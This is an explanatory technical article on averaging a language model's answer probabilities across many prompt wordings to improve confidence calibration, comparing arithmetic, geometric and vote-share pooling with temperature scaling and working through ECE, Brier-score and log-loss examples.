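# Averaging a language model's answers over many prompts to get better-calibrated confidence

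## Confidence, calibration and the ways of combining prompts

A prompt ensemble is a set of prompts that ask one language model the same question in different forms, together with a rule for combining the results. People build them because a model's answer, and its confidence in that answer, depend on how the question is phrased. *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (Liao, Zheng and Yang, 2022) cites a drop of up to 60 points from a badly chosen prompt alone, on a task of natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the share of questions the model gets right. If each wording pushes confidence a little too high or too low, averaging over several wordings might improve calibration.

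### Reading a probability off a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, turned this product into a confidence by dividing it by the sum of the same products over all candidate answers:

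$$P_N(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x)}$$

Each candidate's probability is divided by the candidates' total because some probability always goes to continuations that aren't answers. Suppose that after "Answer:" the token "Yes" has probability 0.57 and "No" has 0.03, while the other 0.40 goes to openings such as "It" or "Well". The confidence in "yes" is then 0.57/(0.57 + 0.03) = 0.95.

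Multiple-choice questions need only one pass per prompt, because each option's label (A, B, C, D) is a single token. The prompt ends in a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", and the confidence is the probabilities of the four labels as the next token, rescaled to sum to one. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, uses this method. Longer answers need one pass per candidate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about another model's internals, forces each of 20 candidate words in turn, sums the log-probabilities of its tokens and normalises over the 20.

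The wording of a candidate answer affects the probability the model assigns to it. One question in the work of Jiang and colleagues describes Addison, who has practised for months for a driving test, and asks which adjective fits. The model assigned the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When "dedicated" replaced it, the probability was 0.94.

All of this requires log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which vendors have become less willing to provide. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that GPT is the only leading commercial family that still returns them, that Claude never did, and that Gemini stopped at version 3.1 Pro. But *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI among the vendors that return none.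 The papers probably differ because availability depends on the settings. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, and another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) expose no log-probabilities.

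When only text comes back, two readings remain. One can collect several answers and take the vote share, the fraction that agree. Or one can ask the model to state a confidence, as a number or a phrase such as "highly likely". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried both on the chat models of that year, with ten sampled answers per question for the vote share, and found the stated numbers typically the better calibrated. Stated numbers are coarse, though. Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B classify the film reviews of the SST-2 benchmark, and over the whole set it used eight different confidence values, with 95% making up more than half of them. (Vote shares are coarse too: five prompts allow only 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.)

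A model's stated confidence and the log-probabilities of its answer measure different things. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the log-probabilities explained only 4.9% of the variance in stated confidence. A claim that averaging over prompts improves "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure improved.

### Calibration and discrimination

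*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example of calibration, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Because calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, a single wrong answer at 0.8 doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated; one in five should be wrong. A wrong answer at full confidence does show this, and Jiang and colleagues found one. Their T5 model gave a probability of 1.00, to two decimals, that respiration is the process that produces oxygen and sugar, and 0.00 that photosynthesis is.

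To measure calibration on real data, researchers sort *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is an invented case with 100 four-option questions and three bins.

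| Confidence | Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.115. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. The model is underconfident in the bottom bin, but ECE uses absolute values, so the two errors don't cancel. The result also depends somewhat on how the bins are chosen. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hsiao put the same number of predictions into each bin, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

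Two other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0. An answer given at 0.90 scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Log loss (also called negative log-likelihood) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. On a yes/no question, the log loss is 0.11 for 0.90 on the right answer and 2.30 for 0.90 on the wrong one. For 0.99 on the wrong answer, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the log loss is 4.61 and has no upper limit. Lower is better for both. Both are also proper scoring rules, which means that someone who believes the chance is 0.7 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.7.

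ECE lacks that property, so a model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence scores don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this by simulating ten answers to each of 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with half of all answers correct. An estimator that always returns 0.5 gets an ECE of 0.00 on this data, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

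The constant lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and the constant scores 0.50. The Brier score does reflect the constant's lack of discrimination, because it combines calibration and discrimination into one number. It is 0.25 for the constant and 0.00 for an oracle that assigns confidence 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one.

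A third estimator in the same simulation gives every answer to a question the same confidence, which is the chance of success based on the question's difficulty. It scores very well, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but it cannot separate right from wrong among the ten answers to any one question. Conversely, a model can have perfect discrimination and very poor calibration, for example if it is 0.99 confident in every right answer and 0.98 confident in every wrong one.

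The same problem occurs with real models. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged results for Qwen3-32B over four classification datasets and included randomly generated confidences as a control. The random confidences had the lowest, and so best, ECE at 0.223, compared with 0.235 for plainly stated confidence, 0.283 for token probabilities and 0.296 for vote share over four samples. But their AUROC was 0.482, about chance, while the other three ranged from 0.573 to 0.661.

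### What an ensemble can vary

The most obvious part of the prompt to vary is the instruction, which tells the model what to do. Its wording alone can shift calibration a good deal. Hsiao had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. When the prompt warned the model about past overconfidence and asked it to reason first, its calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. An ensemble averages over such differences instead of looking for the best instruction. The answer and the confidence can also come from different prompts. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version for robot control in which the robot acts only on the original command, while 20 rephrasings of it are used only to produce extra confidence values for the average.

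An ensemble can also vary the question and its template, the fixed text and layout into which the question goes. In practice this often changes the answer wording too. Liao and colleagues define a prompt as a pair: a template, plus a mapping from each label to a phrase. One of their sentiment templates asks whether the reviewer would recommend the product, so "positive" becomes "Yes". A template that asked how the reviewer felt would need other words. It is possible to vary the answer wording alone, as Jiang and colleagues did after the "devoted" problem. They translated each candidate into another language and back to get paraphrases, added up the probabilities of all paraphrases of a candidate, and then normalised. (They added rather than averaged because the paraphrases are alternative ways of giving one answer.)

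The last candidate is the order of the options. Four options have 24 possible orders. Before combining the results, one has to map each letter back to its option, because the option labeled B in one order may be labeled D in another.

All of these methods differ from resampling, which draws several answers at random under one unchanged prompt. Resampling estimates the distribution of answers under that prompt and gives no information about other prompts. If one template gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, a thousand samples under it will contain about 950 yeses, even if another template gives "yes" a probability of 0.30. The literature tends to blur this distinction. Xia and colleagues, for instance, describe "consistency-based" methods as using both random sampling and diverse prompts. The distribution under a single prompt can still be well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on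 Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the confidence. They found good calibration in base models, which have no training beyond text prediction, when the models answered directly. Calibration broke down after reinforcement learning on instructions, and also when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

The members of an ensemble of different models differ in training and abilities, and their confidences may not be on the same scale. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) therefore recalibrates each model's raw confidence before combining them. A prompt ensemble uses the same model weights for every prompt, so whatever the model has learned wrongly is present under all of them.

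### Three rules and one example

Let $p_k(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under prompt $k$, for $K$ prompts. The arithmetic average, which forecasters call a linear pool, is

$$p_{\text{arith}}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y)$$

The geometric average takes the mean of the log-probabilities and turns it back into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_{\text{geo}}(y) = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(y')\right)}$$

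The vote share counts the prompts under which $y$ is the most probable answer:

$$v(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y = \arg\max_{y'} p_k(y')\,\right]$$

Liao and colleagues list the same three rules, as does *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis* (2023). Both works use the rules to pick an answer, so they leave out the normalisation, which is needed to get a confidence.

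For example, a model might give "yes" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30 when asked the same yes/no question with five templates. The arithmetic average is 3.40/5 = 0.68. For the geometric average, the fifth root of the product is 0.614 for "yes" and 0.199 for "no", and normalizing with 0.614/(0.614 + 0.199) gives 0.75 for "yes". The vote share is 0.60, because three of the five templates favour "yes".

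| Rule | Confidence in "yes" | Log loss if "yes" is right | Log loss if "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic average | 0.68 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
| Geometric average | 0.75 | 0.28 | 1.41 |
| Vote share | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

All three rules give the answer "yes", but with different levels of confidence. The geometric average is highest because it works on a logarithmic scale, where probabilities near 0 or 1 lie far from the middle. With two candidates, it is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These are 2.94 for the template at 0.95 and only −0.85 for the one at 0.30, so the confident template affects the average much more. If the 0.95 were raised to 0.999, the geometric average would rise to 0.87, while the arithmetic average would rise only to 0.69 and the vote share would not change. A single template that gave "yes" a probability of exactly zero would make the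 geometric average zero.

The vote share is 0.60 if each template contributes one vote for its likelier answer. If the votes are random samples instead, the template at 0.40 produces a "yes" four times in ten. With equally many samples from each template, the share of yeses approaches 0.68, the arithmetic average. So two papers that report a "vote over prompts" may be reporting different quantities.

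### Temperature scaling

The main alternative to an ensemble is to keep one prompt and correct its probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the log-probability of every candidate by one number, *T*, and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to one. A *T* above 1 flattens the distribution and a *T* below 1 sharpens it. With *T* = 2, a "yes" at 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one at 0.30 becomes 0.40. One picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. The order of the candidates never changes, so accuracy stays the same, as does the AUROC of the "yes" probabilities on yes/no questions. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that log-probabilities work just as well here as the network's raw scores. They also distinguish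 this use of temperature from the better-known one, in which users set it by hand, without labelled data, to make generated text more or less varied.

### Three views of the spread

There are three competing views on how to handle a spread like the one from 0.95 down to 0.30. The first is that each template's wording adds its own error to an underlying estimate. Averaging partly cancels these errors, so the average has a lower expected loss than a template picked at random. The second view is that most of the trouble is general overconfidence, which a fitted temperature can remove from a single prompt with a fifth of the inference compute. The third is that there may be no underlying estimate to recover, since the model gives "yes" the higher probability under three templates and "no" under two. Reporting a confidence of 0.68, which none of the five templates produced, would then hide the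 lack of a stable belief.

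## The case for averaging: wording effects as error that cancels

The argument for averaging starts from the person who writes the prompt. Someone who wants to know whether a film review is positive could ask in a hundred different ways, and the one they happen to choose has no effect on the review. So it shouldn't affect the probability that the review is positive either. Of the five templates' probabilities for "yes", which ran from 0.95 down to 0.30, at most one can be right, and whatever varies with the wording is error. Without labelled data nobody can tell which templates are too high and which too low. Averaging doesn't require that knowledge, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel anyway. (A Bayesian would treat the prompt as a hidden variable and average over it.)

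Hua, Svegliato and colleagues make this case for multiple-choice questions in *Calibrating Black Box LLMs with Prompt Variations*. They have the model rewrite each question into versions with "identical semantic meaning", then average the answer probabilities across versions. They suggest that each version may send the computation through a different region of the network, where confidence comes out too high or too low, but they don't test this hypothesis.

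### Origins in image recognition

Computer-vision researchers were averaging predictions over versions of an image, a method they call test-time augmentation, long before anyone did the same with prompts. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) cites an early case in which Krizhevsky and colleagues cut five patches out of each image, added their mirror images, and averaged the network's probabilities over the ten. Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) supplied a theory in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*. A scan is one of many images a scanner could have made of the same organ, at other angles and with other noise, so a prediction from it may be biased by its particular angle and noise. They therefore draw angles and noise at random, run the network on each version and combine the results.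 The argument for prompt ensembles is the same, since a question can be worded in many ways and an answer to one wording may be biased by that wording.

Deep ensembles vary the network instead of the input. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and took the arithmetic average of their probabilities. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, log loss fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. Prompt ensembles also use averaging, but all their answers come from the same trained network, so there is less reason to expect their errors to be independent.

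### The Brier score of an average

For the Brier score, the benefit of averaging is a matter of algebra. Let $y$ be 1 if "yes" is correct and 0 if it isn't, let $p_k$ be the probability of "yes" under prompt $k$, and let $\bar p$ be the arithmetic average over $K$ prompts. Each prompt's error splits into two parts:

$$p_k - y = (p_k - \bar p) + (\bar p - y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the prompts gives

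$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-y)^2 = (\bar p-y)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2 + 2(\bar p-y)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)$$

Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the last term vanishes. What remains, after rearranging, is

$$\underbrace{(\bar p-y)^2}_{\text{loss of the average}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-y)^2}_{\text{average loss}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2}_{\text{variance between prompts}}$$

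*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) credits this result to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds for weighted averages.

In the five-template example, if "yes" is correct, the squared errors are 0.0025, 0.0100, 0.0225, 0.3600 and 0.4900, which average 0.177. The variance between the templates is 0.075. The averaged forecast of 0.68 has a loss of 0.32² = 0.102, which equals 0.177 − 0.075. If "no" is correct, the losses are much larger (0.462 = 0.537 − 0.075), but the gain is still 0.075, so one can compute it without knowing the answer. McAfee and Barnes (2025) note in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, a paper on forecasting El Niño with ensembles of networks, that the equality also holds for more than two outcomes if one sums the variance over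 them.

Since a variance can't be negative, the averaged confidence never has a higher Brier score than the individual confidences have on average. This is true for every question, even when the errors aren't independent.

### The same guarantee for log loss

The logarithm is a concave function: a straight line between two points on its curve lies below the curve. The logarithm of an average is therefore at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If $y$ now stands for the correct answer, then

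$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(y)\right) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \bigl(-\log p_k(y)\bigr)$$

The left side is the log loss of the arithmetic average, and the right side is the average log loss of the prompts. In the example, these are 0.386 and 0.488 if "yes" is correct, and 1.139 and 1.613 if "no" is correct. With log loss, the gain from averaging therefore depends on which answer is correct. It is 0.10 for "yes" and 0.47 for "no".

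Wood and colleagues prove that an exact decomposition for log loss requires combining the prompts with the normalised geometric average. In the example, its loss is 0.207 below the prompts' average loss whichever answer is correct. But its loss is still higher than the arithmetic average's if the answer is "no", so this doesn't make it the better rule.

McAfee and Barnes extend the guarantee to proper scoring rules in general, arguing that these rules are convex. The Brier score and log loss are convex, but the spherical score, which is also proper, is not convex everywhere.

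### The average member and the best member

Both guarantees are relative to the ensemble's average member, whose loss is what someone can expect from picking a template at random. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member. If "yes" is correct, the template at 0.95 has a Brier loss of 0.0025, far below the ensemble's 0.102. On a single yes/no question, some template always does at least as well as the ensemble.

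Over many questions this can change, because different templates may be best on different questions. Suppose the answer to two questions is "yes", and one template gives it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 while another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Each template has a Brier score of 0.13. The average gives 0.7 both times and scores 0.09, which beats both. The algebra doesn't guarantee that an average will beat every member, but McAfee and Barnes report that their ensembles of networks did.

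The guarantees don't cover accuracy either. If three of five templates lead to a wrong answer on a question, the majority vote is wrong too, and accuracy on that question drops from an average of 40% to zero.

### How averaging changes confidence

Supporters of averaging hope in particular that it will reduce overconfidence. In the example, three templates favour "yes", with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and two favour "no", with confidences of 0.60 and 0.70. The mean of these confidences is 0.80, but the averaged distribution has a confidence of only 0.68 in "yes", because the two templates that favour "no" give "yes" probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30. If all five had favoured "yes", the two numbers would be equal. Averaging therefore lowers confidence when the templates disagree about the answer, but not when they are all confident in the same wrong answer.

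The geometric average moderates less here, at 0.75, because very confident templates dominate it.

Lowering confidence improves calibration only if the confidence was too high. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, show this with a score. They take a forecast's Brier score and subtract *p*(1 − *p*), the Brier score expected if the forecast *p* were exactly right. The result is zero for calibrated forecasts, positive for overconfident ones and negative for underconfident ones. Averaging forecasts lowers this score by twice the variance between them. So if the forecasts are calibrated but don't always agree, their average is underconfident.

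For example, suppose half of a set of yes/no questions are about arithmetic and half are about history, and "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Under template A, the model answers arithmetic questions with 0.9 confidence and is right 90% of the time, but on history questions it gives "yes" and "no" 0.5 each. Under template B, it does the same with the two subjects swapped.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
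|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.70 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Template B | 0.70 | 70% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Arithmetic average | 0.70 | 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The average combines the information in the model's answers to each template, so its accuracy rises to 90%, while its confidence stays at 0.70. The Brier score improves by 0.04, exactly the variance between the templates, but ECE goes from perfect to poor. ECE therefore has no guarantee like the one for the Brier score.

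*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes, from theory and tests on image classifiers, that an ensemble's output needs recalibrating even when its members are calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery measured how much ensembling worsened calibration in networks trained on blends of pairs of images, which tends to make them underconfident. In one case on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, single models had an average ECE of 4.92%, while their ensemble had an ECE of 9.05%.

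Something similar happened with prompts on the marketing set, one of nine question sets that Hua and colleagues used. The Brier score fell from 0.13 to 0.12, while ECE rose from 0.037 to 0.047. This set had the lowest ECE before averaging, which fits the theory, but it had only 100 questions, so the rise could be noise. ECE fell on the other eight sets.

### When a paraphrase changes the question

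All of this assumes that the prompts have the same meaning. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, point out that this is easier to ensure with images, because a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat, but replacing one word can change what a sentence means. They turned each factual question into 30 prompts by swapping in synonyms, deleting common words, and translating the question into another language and back. "Where is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" became "Accordingly is Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?" in one version. Another version, translated through Japanese, contained the phrase "the goodly places" and produced the answer "Mount of Olives". The original prompt produced the correct answer, Heidelberg, but across all 30 prompts, four produced Heidelberg and seven produced "Erlangen, Germany", which became the combined answer.

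Kamoda and colleagues blame such failures mainly on bad paraphrases, and they have some evidence. When they had GPT-3 write the paraphrases and dropped one relation that was hard to reword, averaging improved the accuracy of every T5 model they tested except the largest. But bad paraphrases don't fully explain the Gadamer case, because one of the prompts that led to Erlangen was "Where's Hans-Georg Gadamer buried?", which differs from the original only by a contraction.

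The Brier decomposition still holds when a paraphrase is broken, but it is less reassuring. Suppose four good templates give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and a garbled one gives it 0.1. The variance between prompts is 0.102, which looks like a large gain from averaging. But the garbled template also raises the average loss from 0.010 to 0.170, so the ensemble's loss is 0.068, nearly seven times what it would be without that template.

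In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) compared kinds of variation on six benchmarks, using 400 questions from each and Claude 4.5 Haiku as the main model. They measured majority-vote accuracy, not calibration, and they warn against treating the vote as a calibrated confidence.

| What varied | Questions on which the answers disagreed | Gain in accuracy over one run (points) |
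|---|---|---|
| Only the random sampling | 22.8% | 0.9 |
| Wording, by paraphrase | 27.4% | 1.8 |
| Spelling, by random typos | 37.8% | 1.2 |

Typos caused the most disagreement, but paraphrases improved accuracy the most. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful only if the prompt keeps its meaning. The confidence intervals for the three accuracy gains overlap, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

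Averaging also fails to cancel errors when every version is readable but all of them push the prediction the same way. Shanmugam and colleagues found that cropping photographs favours small or off-centre objects, so that a palace is labelled a "dome". Averaging over crops, flips and zooms improved accuracy overall, but when it changed one ImageNet classifier's label, the new label was wrong a little over a third of the time. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) reports a worse case, in which averaging over altered images of blood cells raised a small network's ECE from 0.011 to 0.136. For most of the networks tested, accuracy dropped sharply with one altered copy and didn't recover with a hundred, as one would expect if the copies shared a bias. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a single author and images of 28 by 28 pixels. Templates can share a bias in the same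 way. If all of them ask whether a reviewer would recommend a product, they miss the people who liked it but wouldn't recommend it, and adding more such templates won't help.

Averaging cancels a bias only if some prompts in the set bias the answer in the opposite direction. Option order suits averaging because one can run every order. A constant additive preference for one position then adds the same amount to every option's average.

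### Errors that the prompts share

Even good paraphrases go to the same model, so their errors will tend to coincide. Suppose that each prompt's error has variance $s^2$ across questions and that the errors of any two prompts have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of $N$ errors consists of $N$ variances of $s^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

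$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{Ns^2 + N(N-1)\,rs^2}{N^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

If the errors are independent, $r$ is 0 and averaging five prompts cuts the variance to $0.2s^2$. With $r = 0.6$, it cuts the variance only to $s^2(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 0.68s^2$. The typical size of an error, which is the square root of the variance, then falls by just 18%. Ten prompts would bring the variance to $0.64s^2$, and no number of prompts can bring it below $0.6s^2$. Any constant bias adds to this error, and averaging doesn't reduce it.

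The 0.6 is only an illustration, but correlation limits other ensembles too. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues cite a result by Breiman that bounds the error of a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) in terms of the strength of the trees and the correlation between them. Errors are probably more correlated across prompts than across separately trained networks, because the same model, with the same weights, answers every prompt.

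## The case for recalibrating a single prompt instead

If prompts to one model share most of their errors, averaging over them removes little of that error. It mainly pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, and a temperature can do that with one run per question. The five templates in the running example average 0.68, and a temperature of 3.9 also turns the first template's 0.95 into 0.68. For 1,000 questions, five templates take 5,000 runs, while one template takes 1,050, including 50 on labelled questions to fit the temperature.

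A fitted temperature also flattens the model's probabilities by the right amount, at least on the data used to fit it. An ensemble flattens them according to how much the templates disagree, which may have little to do with how overconfident the model is. Averaging brings Rahaman and Thiery's overconfidence score to zero only if the variance between templates happens to be half the templates' average score. If every template gives the same answer a confidence of 0.95 and the model is right 70% of the time, averaging changes nothing, while a temperature of about 3.5 lowers the confidence to 0.70.

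### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is too timid

Averaging forecasts from several experts causes a related problem. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, studied experts who give a probability distribution for an unknown number. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), he proved that any weighted average of two different calibrated distributions is uncalibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state the same for event probabilities and add that the average lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are too far from 0 and 1.

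For yes/no questions, the proof needs only a few lines. Let $Y$ be 1 if "yes" is right and 0 if it isn't, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two calibrated forecasts, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over all questions. Among the questions to which forecast $k$ gives a probability of 0.7, $Y$ averages 0.7, so the product $Yp_k$ averages 0.7². The same holds at every other probability, and therefore

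$$\mathbb{E}[Y p_k] = \mathbb{E}[p_k^2]$$

Now take the arithmetic average $\bar p = (p_1+p_2)/2$. Averaging the equation over the two forecasts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \bar p] = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{p_1^2+p_2^2}{2}\right] = \mathbb{E}[\bar p^2] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

If $\bar p$ were calibrated, $\mathbb{E}[Y\bar p]$ would equal $\mathbb{E}[\bar p^2]$, so the last term would have to be zero. That happens only if the two forecasts are always equal.

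The equation also shows the direction of the error. Moving $\mathbb{E}[\bar p^2]$ to the left shows that $(Y-\bar p)\,\bar p$ has a positive average, even though $Y-\bar p$ averages zero. "Yes" is therefore right more often than the average forecast implies when that forecast is high, and less often when it is low. This is why answers with an averaged confidence of 0.7 were right 90% of the time in the earlier example with arithmetic and history questions.

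Two forecasters with separate evidence show how far off an average can be. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and each forecaster is calibrated and always says either 0.8 or 0.2. Suppose also that they are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one forecaster's number gives no information about the other's. A forecast of 0.8 is then four times as likely when "yes" is true as when "no" is true. If both say 0.8, the odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 after the first forecast and 16:1 after the second, so the warranted probability is 16/17, or about 0.94, while the average is 0.80.

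| The two forecasts | Share of questions | Arithmetic average | Share on which "yes" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 94% |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 6% |

Each forecaster has an ECE of zero, but their average has an ECE of 0.096. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to the average removes this error completely, because it doubles the log-odds, turning 4:1 odds into 16:1. The average needs to be more confident here, whereas people usually use temperature to reduce confidence.

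Ranjan and Gneiting's own correction is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through a curve with two parameters, α and β. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, says these can be estimated by maximum likelihood. Setting both to 1 leaves the average unchanged, while setting both to 3 raises 0.80 to 0.942, almost exactly the probability that the two forecasts together justify. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) still describes this method as less widely used than the plain average.

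A 1989 review by Clemen, quoted in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, called the evidence that combining forecasts makes them more accurate "virtually unanimous". But gains in accuracy can cause miscalibration. In *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, Wu and Gales note that an ensemble's confidence in its answer can't exceed its members' average confidence in their own answers. If each member's average confidence equals its accuracy, the ensemble's average confidence is at most the members' average accuracy. An ensemble that is more accurate than its calibrated members must therefore be underconfident.

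### What survives for prompts

Unlike the two forecasters in the table, prompts to one model don't give independent answers, because the same weights produce them all. Suppose the second of two templates repeats the first template's number 90% of the time and otherwise behaves like an independent forecaster. When both give 0.8, the warranted probability is only 0.81. Multiplying the odds as if the templates were independent would produce a badly overconfident estimate.

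The proof still holds when the prompts are dependent, because it assumes only that their forecasts are calibrated and sometimes differ. Dependence affects only the size of the error, which shrinks as the forecasts come to agree. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) makes the related point that a linear pool tends towards underconfidence as the crowd grows more diverse.

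The calibration assumption usually fails for language models. If every template is overconfident, averaging helps by lowering confidence, until it lowers it too far. If the templates are already calibrated, as they may be for a base model, averaging can only make calibration worse. An improvement in ECE from averaging therefore doesn't by itself show that wording errors have cancelled, because simply lowering an overconfident model's confidence would improve ECE too.

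### Calibrating before or after pooling

Rahaman and Thiery tested this directly with networks trained on CIFAR-100. They fitted temperatures either to each network separately or to the average. (Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all classes, so it can go up to 2.)

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
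| Average of networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single network with fitted temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of networks that each have a fitted temperature | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average with one temperature fitted afterwards | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Averaging cut the ECE of the overconfident networks from 9.8% to 5.9%. After each network was recalibrated with its own temperature, averaging raised ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. The theory predicts this result, and it makes the order of recalibrating and averaging important. Recalibrating five templates and then averaging them may give worse calibration than averaging them without recalibration.

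Adding members doesn't fix this. In another test with networks that were underconfident from the start, ECE rose from 7.3% for one network to 12.4% for four and 13.9% for fifteen, although the Brier score kept improving. Fitting a temperature to the average of fifteen reduced ECE to 3.2%. Rahaman and Thiery also tried taking the median, or dropping outliers before averaging, and found no consistent gain from either.

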